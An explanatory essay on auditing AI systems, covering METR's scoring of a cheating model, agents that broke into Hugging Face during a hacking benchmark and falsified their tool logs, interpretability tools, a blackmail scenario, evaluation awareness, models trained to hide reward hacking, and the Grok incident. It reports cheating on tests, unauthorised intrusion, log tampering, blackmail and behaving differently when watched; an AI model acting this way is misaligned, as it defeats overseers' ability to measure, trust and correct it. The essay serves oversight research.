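In June 2026, the measured ability of a leading model varied more than twentyfold depending on how a few such runs were scored. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was estimating the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a task's length is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

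The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR scored the runs with cheating as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. When it discarded those runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

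Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It cheats in four runs, and of the other six, three succeed and three fail. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the auditor discards the four runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Because the horizon is defined by a 50% success rate, the scoring rule determines whether this task falls beyond, on or within it.

Anyone judging whether the model can do work of this length honestly needs to know how those four runs would have gone if cheating had been impossible, and the records don't show that. Counting the runs as failures underestimates the model if it sometimes cheats on tasks it could have done, while discarding them overestimates it if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can get a passing score by any means, which is a different ability.

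Without the process records, METR would probably have reported a very high score without knowing that anything was wrong. The records showed that the score was unreliable, but METR still couldn't calculate the right one. It turned to other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors. Any rule for scoring runs that involve cheating also depends on detecting it, since a run with undetected cheating counts as an honest success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

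METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would be more worried by a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection, and a traditional test before release couldn't show whether it had. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

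### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From the break-in alone, an investigator might have guessed that the agents wanted the answers to the exercises, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reaches a different conclusion.

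Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Many of the agents were working on exercises that a flaw in the benchmark had made impossible to solve by the prescribed method. They had already found another way to produce the answer to any exercise. But in their reasoning and messages, they expressed the belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an improperly obtained answer. They did not know how the scorer worked, and they hoped to find clues in records of other runs on Hugging Face. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

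Their belief was false. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, and that the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An investigator could have studied the break-in and the scoring software without discovering that the agents were trying to get past a check that didn't exist.

The timing of the attack, as well as what the agents wrote about themselves, supports METR's account of the motive. The message board shows that the agents could produce the answers within hours of the board's creation on 8 July, and the main attack came on 11 July. Agents who already have the answers are unlikely to put so much effort into stealing them. If METR is right, better protection for the answer key would have done little about this motive, but removing the impossible exercises might have helped a great deal.

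The agents had experimented with falsifying the log of their own tool calls, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it noticed were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, though METR isn't sure why. The advice to believe the log over the trace therefore holds only if the agent can't alter the log.

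There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR worries that its anecdotes may therefore be too charitable, and says it might not have noticed if the assistants had lied.

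OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR says that, apart from omissions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI had also deactivated the model behind most of the attack, so METR couldn't test whether fresh copies would still attack if told that nobody would check their transcripts. Without that test, the case for the motive is good but circumstantial, and it applies only to that week in July.

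### Traces that a program can check

Investigators would need less help from unreliable assistants if ordinary software could check the traces. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write its reasoning in a fixed format that looks like code. Each step has a name from a short list, a stated input and a stated output. The steps don't run as code, but a program can search and count them.

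One study tested a model on medical calculations. The model read a patient's notes and worked out a score, either from a formula or from a set of rules that each added points. In the study's example of a flawed trace, the model takes the wrong measurement from the notes, skips one of the rules and fails to check a unit, yet arrives at the right score. A test of outputs would mark this answer correct, and training that rewards only correct answers would reinforce the errors behind it.

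A program can catch the skipped rule by comparing the number of rules with the number of steps that evaluate a rule. On the rule-based calculations, 14% of the model's traces failed this check. The model's answers were right 21% of the time when the trace failed and 47% when it passed. The most common failure, adding up the points incorrectly, occurred in 20% of traces. The model's answers were right in 26% of those cases and 48% of the rest.

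By a rough calculation from these figures, the addition check caught about 27% of the wrong answers and flagged about 12% of the right ones. Failing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 2.2, while passing multiplies them by about 0.8. A pass therefore provides very little reassurance, and 52% of the answers whose traces passed were wrong. That isn't surprising, because most of the checks test only the form of the trace, and a model can write one step for every rule while misreading the patient's notes in each of them.

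On the formula-based calculations, 49% of traces failed a check for exact arithmetic, but they were about as accurate (84%) as those that passed (83%). The benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, so a trace can fail the check and still be marked correct. Whether such a trace is defective depends on whether the auditor's requirement is about the answer or the working.

Someone has to write these checks by hand for each task. Leng and colleagues instead built statistical models of the usual order of steps and used them to look for unusual traces. With one such model, the most typical third of traces on the formula-based calculations led to the right answer 97% of the time, and the least typical third 72%. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 examples of the fixed form and tested it on the rule-based calculations, its most typical traces were right less often than its least typical ones,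 though the difference wasn't statistically significant. An auditor who assumes that usual traces are sound will miss any mistake that a model makes regularly.

### Reviewing the reasoning without the answer

A reviewer who knows the right answer may be too lenient with a bad argument that reaches it, and in ordinary use there is often no answer key. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) therefore had one language model review another's reasoning blind, judging whether the steps supported the conclusion without knowing whether the conclusion was true. The original model then received the criticism and could revise its answer.

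One experiment used 500 school mathematics problems, each with a confident but wrong hint from the user. In one problem, Llama 3.3 correctly worked out that 20 and 25 make 45, then gave the total as 50 to agree with the hint. A reviewer could point out the contradiction without knowing which number was right. Across all 500 problems, Llama's accuracy was 96.2% without hints, 90.2% with them and 96.6% after a firmly worded review. Five other models also improved, by 2.6 to 5.8 percentage points.

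Chang and Geng attach significance to Llama ending up above its original score, but the difference is two problems out of 500, well within sampling error. The size of the recovery is also hard to interpret. In the 45-or-50 example, the reviewer pointed out the contradiction but also told the model not to give priority to outside hints, and that instruction alone might have helped. Politely worded reviews could do harm. After one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer and invented a set-up fee to justify the user's wrong one.

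The results were worse on 1,000 questions about cause and effect, which contained traps such as correlations that could be mistaken for causes. The reviewer detected between 77% and 91% of errors, depending on the model under review, but about half of those remained after revision. Models also abandoned between 21% and 32% of their correct answers. Only Llama and Claude improved by a statistically significant amount.

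The choice of reviewer also mattered. With GPT-4o as the reviewer, Claude's responses to criticism produced a net gain of 30 correct answers. When Chang and Geng assessed the same responses with the stronger GPT-5.2, they found a net loss of 11. All the models under review are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. The dependence on the reviewer is probably a more lasting problem, because the reviewer is itself a language model with biases. Chang and Geng also didn't test what happens when a model tries to deceive the reviewer.

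In 51 of the causal questions, every model kept giving a wrong answer whatever the reviewer did. In the traces, the models identified their variables and reasoned coherently, but the bias was already in the derivation, so the reviewer could find no contradiction between the steps and the conclusion. The bank's assistant B could pass a blind review in the same way. It might write that people in a certain postcode often default, that the applicant lives there, and that the bank should therefore refuse the loan. The bank would have to check its repayment records to find out whether the first statement is true.

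## The case for examining what persists across interactions

Each output or reasoning trace comes from a single interaction. If B refuses an applicant and its trace cites her postcode, the bank has learned about one decision. But the bank wants to know how B will treat next year's applicants, and those decisions will come from the same weights and surrounding software. If B keeps refusing people because of their postcodes, something that persists in the system must be causing it.

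Assistant C makes the case stronger. During the bank's test it makes the same decisions as A and could write the same reasoning, so neither its outputs nor its traces distinguish it from A. But C still contains the rule it applies to ordinary applicants, and an auditor who could find that rule wouldn't have to get C to apply it during a test. Similarly, an engineer who knows the structure of a glass can predict that it would shatter if dropped, without having to drop it.

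Nobody can yet examine what persists across a language model's interactions as confidently as an engineer can examine a machine. How close auditors get depends on whether they study the model's internals, its general behavioural tendencies or the software around it, because each persists in a different way and needs different methods.

### Why auditors asked for the weights

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated in 2024 and made the opposing case. At that time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had black-box access and limited documentation.

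One objection to black-box auditing is that auditors have to choose the inputs that seem relevant, so they miss failures that ordinary tests don't provoke. One such failure is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without correcting the faulty reasoning behind them.

White-box access gives auditors more methods. They can use gradients to search for an input that elicits a forbidden reply, repeatedly making small changes that make the reply more likely. They can also fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. If a model that refuses to write malware writes it competently after training on a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already. Finally, they can study the model's internal mechanisms.

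Gradient attacks and fine-tuning require access to the model's structure, but the evidence they produce is still an output. The attack finds a failure that a tester might have missed, and fine-tuning shows what a slightly different model can do. Only the study of mechanisms aims to establish directly how the model works. Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its code. The comparison slightly overstates the value of white-box access, because programmers can read code, but nobody can interpret a model's billions of weights without further tools.

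### Probes, autoencoders, ablation and steering

Most of those tools work on activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer, or stage, of a model's calculation. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a list of only two numbers, with h = (2, 1) as B's activation while it processes a certain application.

To build a probe for postcodes, an auditor runs the model on many applications, records the activation for each and labels it "favoured" or "disfavoured". A simple program then finds the direction v and the threshold that best separate the two groups. Suppose it finds v = (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1. The probe's score for this application is

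v · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2,

which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the postcode as disfavoured. If the probe is also accurate on new applications, the activations contain the information. A's activations may contain it too, even if A never uses it. Each probe also measures only the concept that a researcher chose, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

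An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Training adjusts the network to make this total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, so the first term measures the rebuilding error. The second term penalises the use of entries in the list, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The trained network expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions, or "features", chosen from many thousands. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is most active and name it. If a feature is active in passages about rent arrears, bounced cheques and repossessions, they might name it "missed payments". The name is an interpretation, and the method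 does not examine anything the network fails to rebuild.

Neither method shows what the information does. Ablation tests this by removing it. In the example, the auditor subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v:

h − 2v = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new activation scores zero on the probe, and the model finishes its calculation using it. If B now approves the applicant, the direction contributed to the refusal. If B still refuses, the direction may be irrelevant, or the model may encode the same information elsewhere. Removing part of an activation can also impair the model's general performance, so a careful auditor also removes random directions and compares the results.

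Steering works the other way, by adding a direction to the activations. Here h + 3v = (3.8, 3.4), which raises the score from 2 to 5. If steering makes B refuse applicants from favoured postcodes, the direction is enough to cause refusals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, cite an experiment in which researchers injected features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, and the model behaved accordingly. A strong push can create activations that no real application would produce, however, so steering shows what a direction can do and not necessarily what it normally does. (Whether either test singles out the true explanation of a behaviour is a harder question.)

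### Words the model hasn't written

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a way to list the concepts in an activation without training a separate probe for each. For every token in the model's vocabulary, their "Jacobian lens" identifies the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. The calculation rests on an average:

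J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer.

J measures how far a slight change in each number at a middle layer shifts each number at the final layer. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts because the effect in any single prompt might reflect that prompt's peculiarities. To get a ranked list of words, they multiply an activation by J, then apply the table the model uses to turn its final activations into words.

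One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answers "8". In the middle layers, the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the list might track the model's computation without affecting it, a possibility that Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares to a scoreboard at a game. To test this, the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activation with "ant" and left the rest unchanged, and the model answered "6".

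On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might have worked because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work at the same layers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

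The researchers also built ordinary probes for the unspoken concepts and split each probe into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part typically explained 10–15% of a probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also held the lens part fixed. An auditor who builds such a probe may therefore be measuring mostly things that have little effect on the answer.

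Even a concept on the lens's list may not affect how the model does a given task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared on the list whether the model had to name the language or continue the passage. Replacing it with "French" made the model name French as the language and, when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, answer Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. With the same replacement, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

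### Suspected tests and hidden objectives

An experiment on blackmail is more directly relevant to C. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. By the formula for clean runs, that would put the rate below about 1.7% if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because they came from only six prompts. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails.

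Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to fakes and tests. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. Recognising the test was therefore probably one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, because the model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs. The 7% figure is not an estimate of what the model would do to a real executive. The 28 items include "testing", "experiment" and "fals", and removing their directions may change the model in ways that believing the emails are real would not.

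Another of their ablations is more informative. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real), the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so it doesn't make every model less honest on this test. This is evidence about a cause in training, and auditors can rarely get such evidence from outputs. The result was less clear on a second test, where the removal made both models more deceptive.

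The lens can also show signs of an objective when the output doesn't. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. This model and an honest one can both answer "391" when asked for 17 times 23. But even on such neutral questions, "reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for the altered model, and neither appeared for an unaltered one. An auditor wouldn't need to find a question that brought out the misconduct, but would still have to notice those words among others such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", whereas Gurnee and colleagues knew in advance which two to count.

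The choice of question mattered more with a model that had learned to cheat at programming. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its activations at the start of its replies to ordinary programming requests, but not on other subjects. An auditor who studies activations therefore still has to choose inputs, and can miss a tendency that those inputs don't bring out.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens reveals all misaligned reasoning. The directions it finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. It names only concepts that fit in a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. They suspect that a sufficiently practised form of misconduct might bypass these directions, as continuing a Spanish passage does. If B learned its postcode rule from millions of past decisions, "postcode" might never appear on the list. A suspicious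 word is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a list without one is only weak evidence that there is no misconduct.

### Tendencies of behaviour

An auditor without access to a model's weights can still study what persists by checking many conversations for consistent behaviour, such as a medical assistant agreeing with users whatever they believe.

Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, give a reason to expect such tendencies to be general. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, which requires simulating the people and characters in that text. They argue that later training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the model behaves with users. They call this the persona selection model and say the idea isn't original to them. If this is right, dishonesty in one kind of task is evidence about other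 kinds, because the same character carries out all of them. A modest sample of behaviour could then support claims about untested conditions.

Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, since writing it was then merely obedient. This difference is hard to explain by the code alone.

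But a character can also have conditional traits. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain annotations to its code only when it is under evaluation. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it. The model that learned to cheat at programming is a less clear example. After safety training, it behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats but still misbehaved in agentic programming tasks. Someone who had only chatted with it would have wrongly concluded that it was generally honest.

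Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They leave open whether the underlying model might have aims separate from the Assistant's. If it does, the Assistant's traits would be a poor guide to what the system might do. They also admit that it is often hard to tell whether a given behaviour supports the theory. Most of their evidence comes from results that were already known. The theory can explain both general and conditional traits after the fact, but auditors cannot rely on it until it can also predict which kind will appear.

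A more basic check is whether a trait survives rewording. Suppose an auditor tests two medical assistants with ten wordings of the same mistaken belief, 100 times each, and both agree with the user in 300 of the 1,000 answers. The first agrees 30% of the time on every wording. The second always agrees on three of the wordings and never on the other seven. Only the first has a tendency that the auditor could sensibly describe as "agrees 30% of the time". With k wordings and n answers to each, the standard error of the overall rate is

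√(s²/k + m/(kn)),

where s² is the variance of the rates between wordings and m is the average variance of individual answers within a wording. It comes to about 1.4 percentage points for the first assistant and 14 for the second. Collecting more answers to the same ten wordings would shrink the first figure but not the second, which only more wordings can reduce.

Wording can have effects of this sort. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to keep a concept out of mind while copying an unrelated sentence, and used the lens to see how well the models did. Telling them to ignore the concept worked better than telling them not to think about it, although most people would take the two instructions to mean the same thing.

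Testing more wordings does not remove the limits of output sampling, because auditors still infer tendencies from outputs. If the bank reworded its test applications a hundred ways and C recognised every one as a test, C would appear to have a stable tendency to judge people by their repayment history.

### The software around the model

Users rarely deal with a model on its own. Most products add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Many also have a memory of past conversations, a way to retrieve documents or search the web, and filters on inputs and outputs. All of these can change the product's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

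*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products and sorted 3,249 instructions into those that protect users and those that work against them. Nearly every product had at least one protective instruction, but roughly 40% had at least one that worked against users. One prompt forbade the model ever to say that it was an AI. Another told the model to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed" when a command didn't return the expected output. Even an honest model could follow that instruction and report work that never happened.

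A system prompt is unusually easy to audit because it is written in ordinary language, but reading it establishes what the developer told the model to do, not what the model does. Counting protective instructions is also a crude measure of safety because it leaves out what the model learned in training. A model that has already learned never to pose as a human, for example, doesn't need an instruction about it. Lin and colleagues note that companies rarely disclose their prompts, partly for legitimate security reasons, and propose that developers submit them to independent auditors in confidence.

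Reading each part separately may still not be enough. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employer's mental-health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database retrieves her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate service classifies them as signs of a crisis. The language model receives a crisis plan and writes a suitable reply, and the system files a formal report. An auditor who examined only the model would find that it responds sensibly to a crisis plan. Examining the finished product would reveal the overreaction, but the auditor might not be able to tell which part, or combination of parts, caused it.

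The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. If a product has ten components with three settings each, an auditor can try every setting separately in 30 tests, but trying every combination would take 59,049. Trying every pair of settings from different components would take up to 405 tests, which is manageable but can miss problems that arise only when three components interact. Often, no single organisation can see all the components. *Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) describes how privacy filters and a program that standardises medical terms may change a physician's question to a diagnostic tool before it reaches the model, without the physician knowing.

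Aviation regulators require evidence from whole-system tests for faults that arise in the whole system. In AI, most attention still goes to the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% the full system. The paper's own review found 58 publications on auditing how AI systems fit together, nearly two-thirds of which proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. The database search took place in late 2024, so more recent work may have improved the situation.

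A failure of this kind occurred in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. According to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had restored obsolete instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of those posts even when they were extremist, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If that is right, an audit of the model's weights on 6 July would have been out of date two days later, although the weights hadn't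 changed.

xAI had an interest in blaming a faulty update, and "independent" is probably too strong. The posts required both the instructions and a model willing to follow them that far. Elon Musk, who owns the company, said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a tendency of the model. An auditor with access could separate the two influences by running the same users' posts through Grok's model and a different one, each with and without the old instructions. If only Grok's model produced extremist replies, and only with the instructions, then each would have been necessary and neither sufficient. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt, but outsiders can't run this comparison without the rest of the system.

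Two other faults appeared in Grok 4 the same month. The software developer Simon Willison quotes xAI's explanation on his blog and links to the changes the company made (Willison, 2025). When asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk. xAI changed the prompts, adding an instruction to rely on its own independent analysis. An auditor who tested the model without web access would have missed both faults. Even with access to every component, an auditor working before 8 July could not have found the meme, because nobody had made it yet.

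## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

Most predictions from test results don't depend on anything as unforeseeable as Grok's meme, and advocates of output testing think broad, realistic tests justify these predictions. If an assistant decides thousands of varied loan applications well, and next year's applications are similar, it will probably decide those well too. Critics reply, with support from a seventy-year-old theorem, that no finite set of tests can rule out a system that behaves well on exactly those tests and badly elsewhere.

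### Moore's machines

Edward Moore's 1956 theorem concerns deterministic machines with a finite number of internal states. An experimenter can give such a machine inputs and watch its outputs but can't open it. Moore proved that for any finite experiment, some other machine would have produced the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that the states and transitions an experimenter observes could be the whole machine or only part of a larger one. An experiment can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more.

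A box has one button and a light that turns green or red. Someone presses the button 100 times and gets green every time. The box may always show green, or it may count the presses, using 101 states, and show red on the 101st press.

If the tester knows that the box has at most 100 states, the same 100 presses prove that it will always show green. During those presses the box must have returned to an earlier state, and from there it can only repeat itself.

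Moore showed that a bound of this kind also works for machines with many buttons, under three further conditions. The tester must know all the possible inputs and outputs. Every state must be reachable from every other, because otherwise one wrong press could make some states permanently unreachable. No two states may behave identically. With such a bound and these conditions, a finite experiment can identify everything about the machine except the names of its states.

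Engineers use the same idea to check hardware and communication software against a design. In the terms of *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), a set of tests is "k-complete" if it would expose any faulty machine with at most k states more than the design. Such guarantees are expensive. For a classic technique called the W-method, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a number of tests that grows in proportion to

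|S|² · |I|^(e+1),

where |S| is the number of states in the design, |I| the number of inputs and e the number of extra states the tester allows for. With five inputs, allowing for five extra states instead of none multiplies the figure by 3,125.

A language model with a limited input length has a finite number of states, so a bound exists in principle. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, which makes the bound far too large to use in testing. Most models also generate text partly at random, which violates Moore's assumption of determinism.

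Testing can also change the machine. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes a machine, found by Moore, for which an experimenter can tell any two of its states apart, but no experiment reveals which state it started in. An agent that keeps notes between sessions raises a similar problem unless the auditor can restore the notes before each test.

Moore's theorem is that every experiment misses some machine. Each machine could still be caught by some other experiment, so the theorem is weaker than critics sometimes make it sound. For example, pressing the button 101 times would catch the box that turns red on the 101st press. To predict anything, a tester needs a reason to think that the machines the experiment would miss are unlikely.

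### Systems that recognise tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related result about AI systems that pick up cues about whether someone is testing them. The theorem assumes that the auditor observes finitely many interactions and that the behaviour of some possible systems depends on such cues. It also assumes that two of the possible systems behave identically in the observed interactions but differently in others. No test based on the observed interactions can then determine which of the two the auditor has. Santos-Grueiro calls this "normative indistinguishability", because the two systems may follow different norms and still give the auditor the same evidence.

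If two systems are equally likely to take any given action at every step of a test, they are equally likely to produce any given record of the test. Any verdict an auditor calculates from the record is then equally likely for both.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that two such systems exist, which comes close to stating the conclusion. But the cues do add something to Moore's result. Without them, testing every possible application would be enough, if a bank could manage it. Because of the cues, C can approve an application in a test and refuse an identical one in use, so the bank would also have to cover every circumstance in which an application might arrive.

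A and C both satisfy all the assumptions, so the bank's 3,000 decisions can't separate them. The test leaves the odds between them unchanged, perhaps at 1,000 to 1 for A if nothing in the assistant's training would have rewarded C's trick. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit and accepts that tests can find failures and measure compliance under the conditions tested. The bank can also change those conditions. If it suspects that C recognises tests because they arrive in large batches at night, it can add a test case, a good payer from a disfavoured postcode, to an ordinary day's work.

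In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use have them. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%, so the second must have failed on nearly every layout without guardrails.

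Santos-Grueiro then produced the same pattern in a real language model, the small Llama-3.2-3B. After brief training, the model gave one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in ordinary use. It chose the right label every time on new prompts. Ordinary training on modest hardware can therefore produce a system that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. However, Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained the model to behave this way, so the result isn't evidence that models learn such behaviour by accident.

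The switch was also crude. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) and no valid label in two-thirds of the cases. Santos-Grueiro takes the fall from 100% to 15.9% as a measure of how much the evaluation result depended on the exact wording. But the 15.9% combines two very different results, because the model was right in 32% of the reworded evaluations and in just one of the 1,440 reworded cases of ordinary use. Rewording would also have alerted an output tester that something was wrong with this model, though a switch that responded to the meaning of the announcement would be harder to find.

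The theorem comes with a more useful inequality, which limits how far behaviour in use can depart from behaviour in tests:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between an action's probability in tests and its probability in use. I is the information, measured with natural logarithms, that the system's inputs carry about whether it is being tested or in use, if both are equally likely beforehand. When the inputs carry no such information, V is zero.

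Suppose the best available cue lets C guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is being tested. I is then about 0.005, and C's refusal rate in use can differ from its rate in tests by at most 10 percentage points. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the bank would need tests so realistic that C could guess correctly only 50.05% of the time. The inequality is therefore much more useful for common behaviour than for rare harms. It also requires the auditor to know about every cue, including cues no human reader would notice.

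### Evaluation awareness in real models

AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Researchers can count only the recognition they detect, so the true rates may have been higher.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and an honest system may notice a test and carry on as usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the auditor will measure a rate of 4.9%. If it suspects a test in 20.6% of runs, the measured rate is still 4.0%. These figures assume that the runs in which it suspects a test are otherwise typical. If the model is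 most suspicious of the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, the auditor could miss nearly all the misconduct even if the model suspects a test in only a fifth of runs.

An experimenter can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and running the test again. When Gurnee and colleagues did this in the blackmail scenario described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes attempted blackmail, which it had never done in the ordinary test. Even if the suppression had no side effects, the result would show only how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and real use differs from tests in other ways.

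### Carrying a result to a new setting

Philosophers know the critics' argument from a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. All the evidence for "emeralds are green" fits "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Assistant C raises the same problem, because its behaviour in tests fits two claims that predict different behaviour in use.

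Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks when a particular step from observed to unobserved cases has enough support, without trying to solve Goodman's puzzle. This property, called "projectibility", belongs to the step and not to the benchmark. A score on legal questions may be a good guide to performance on further questions written by the same rules but a poor guide to performance on a law firm's research.

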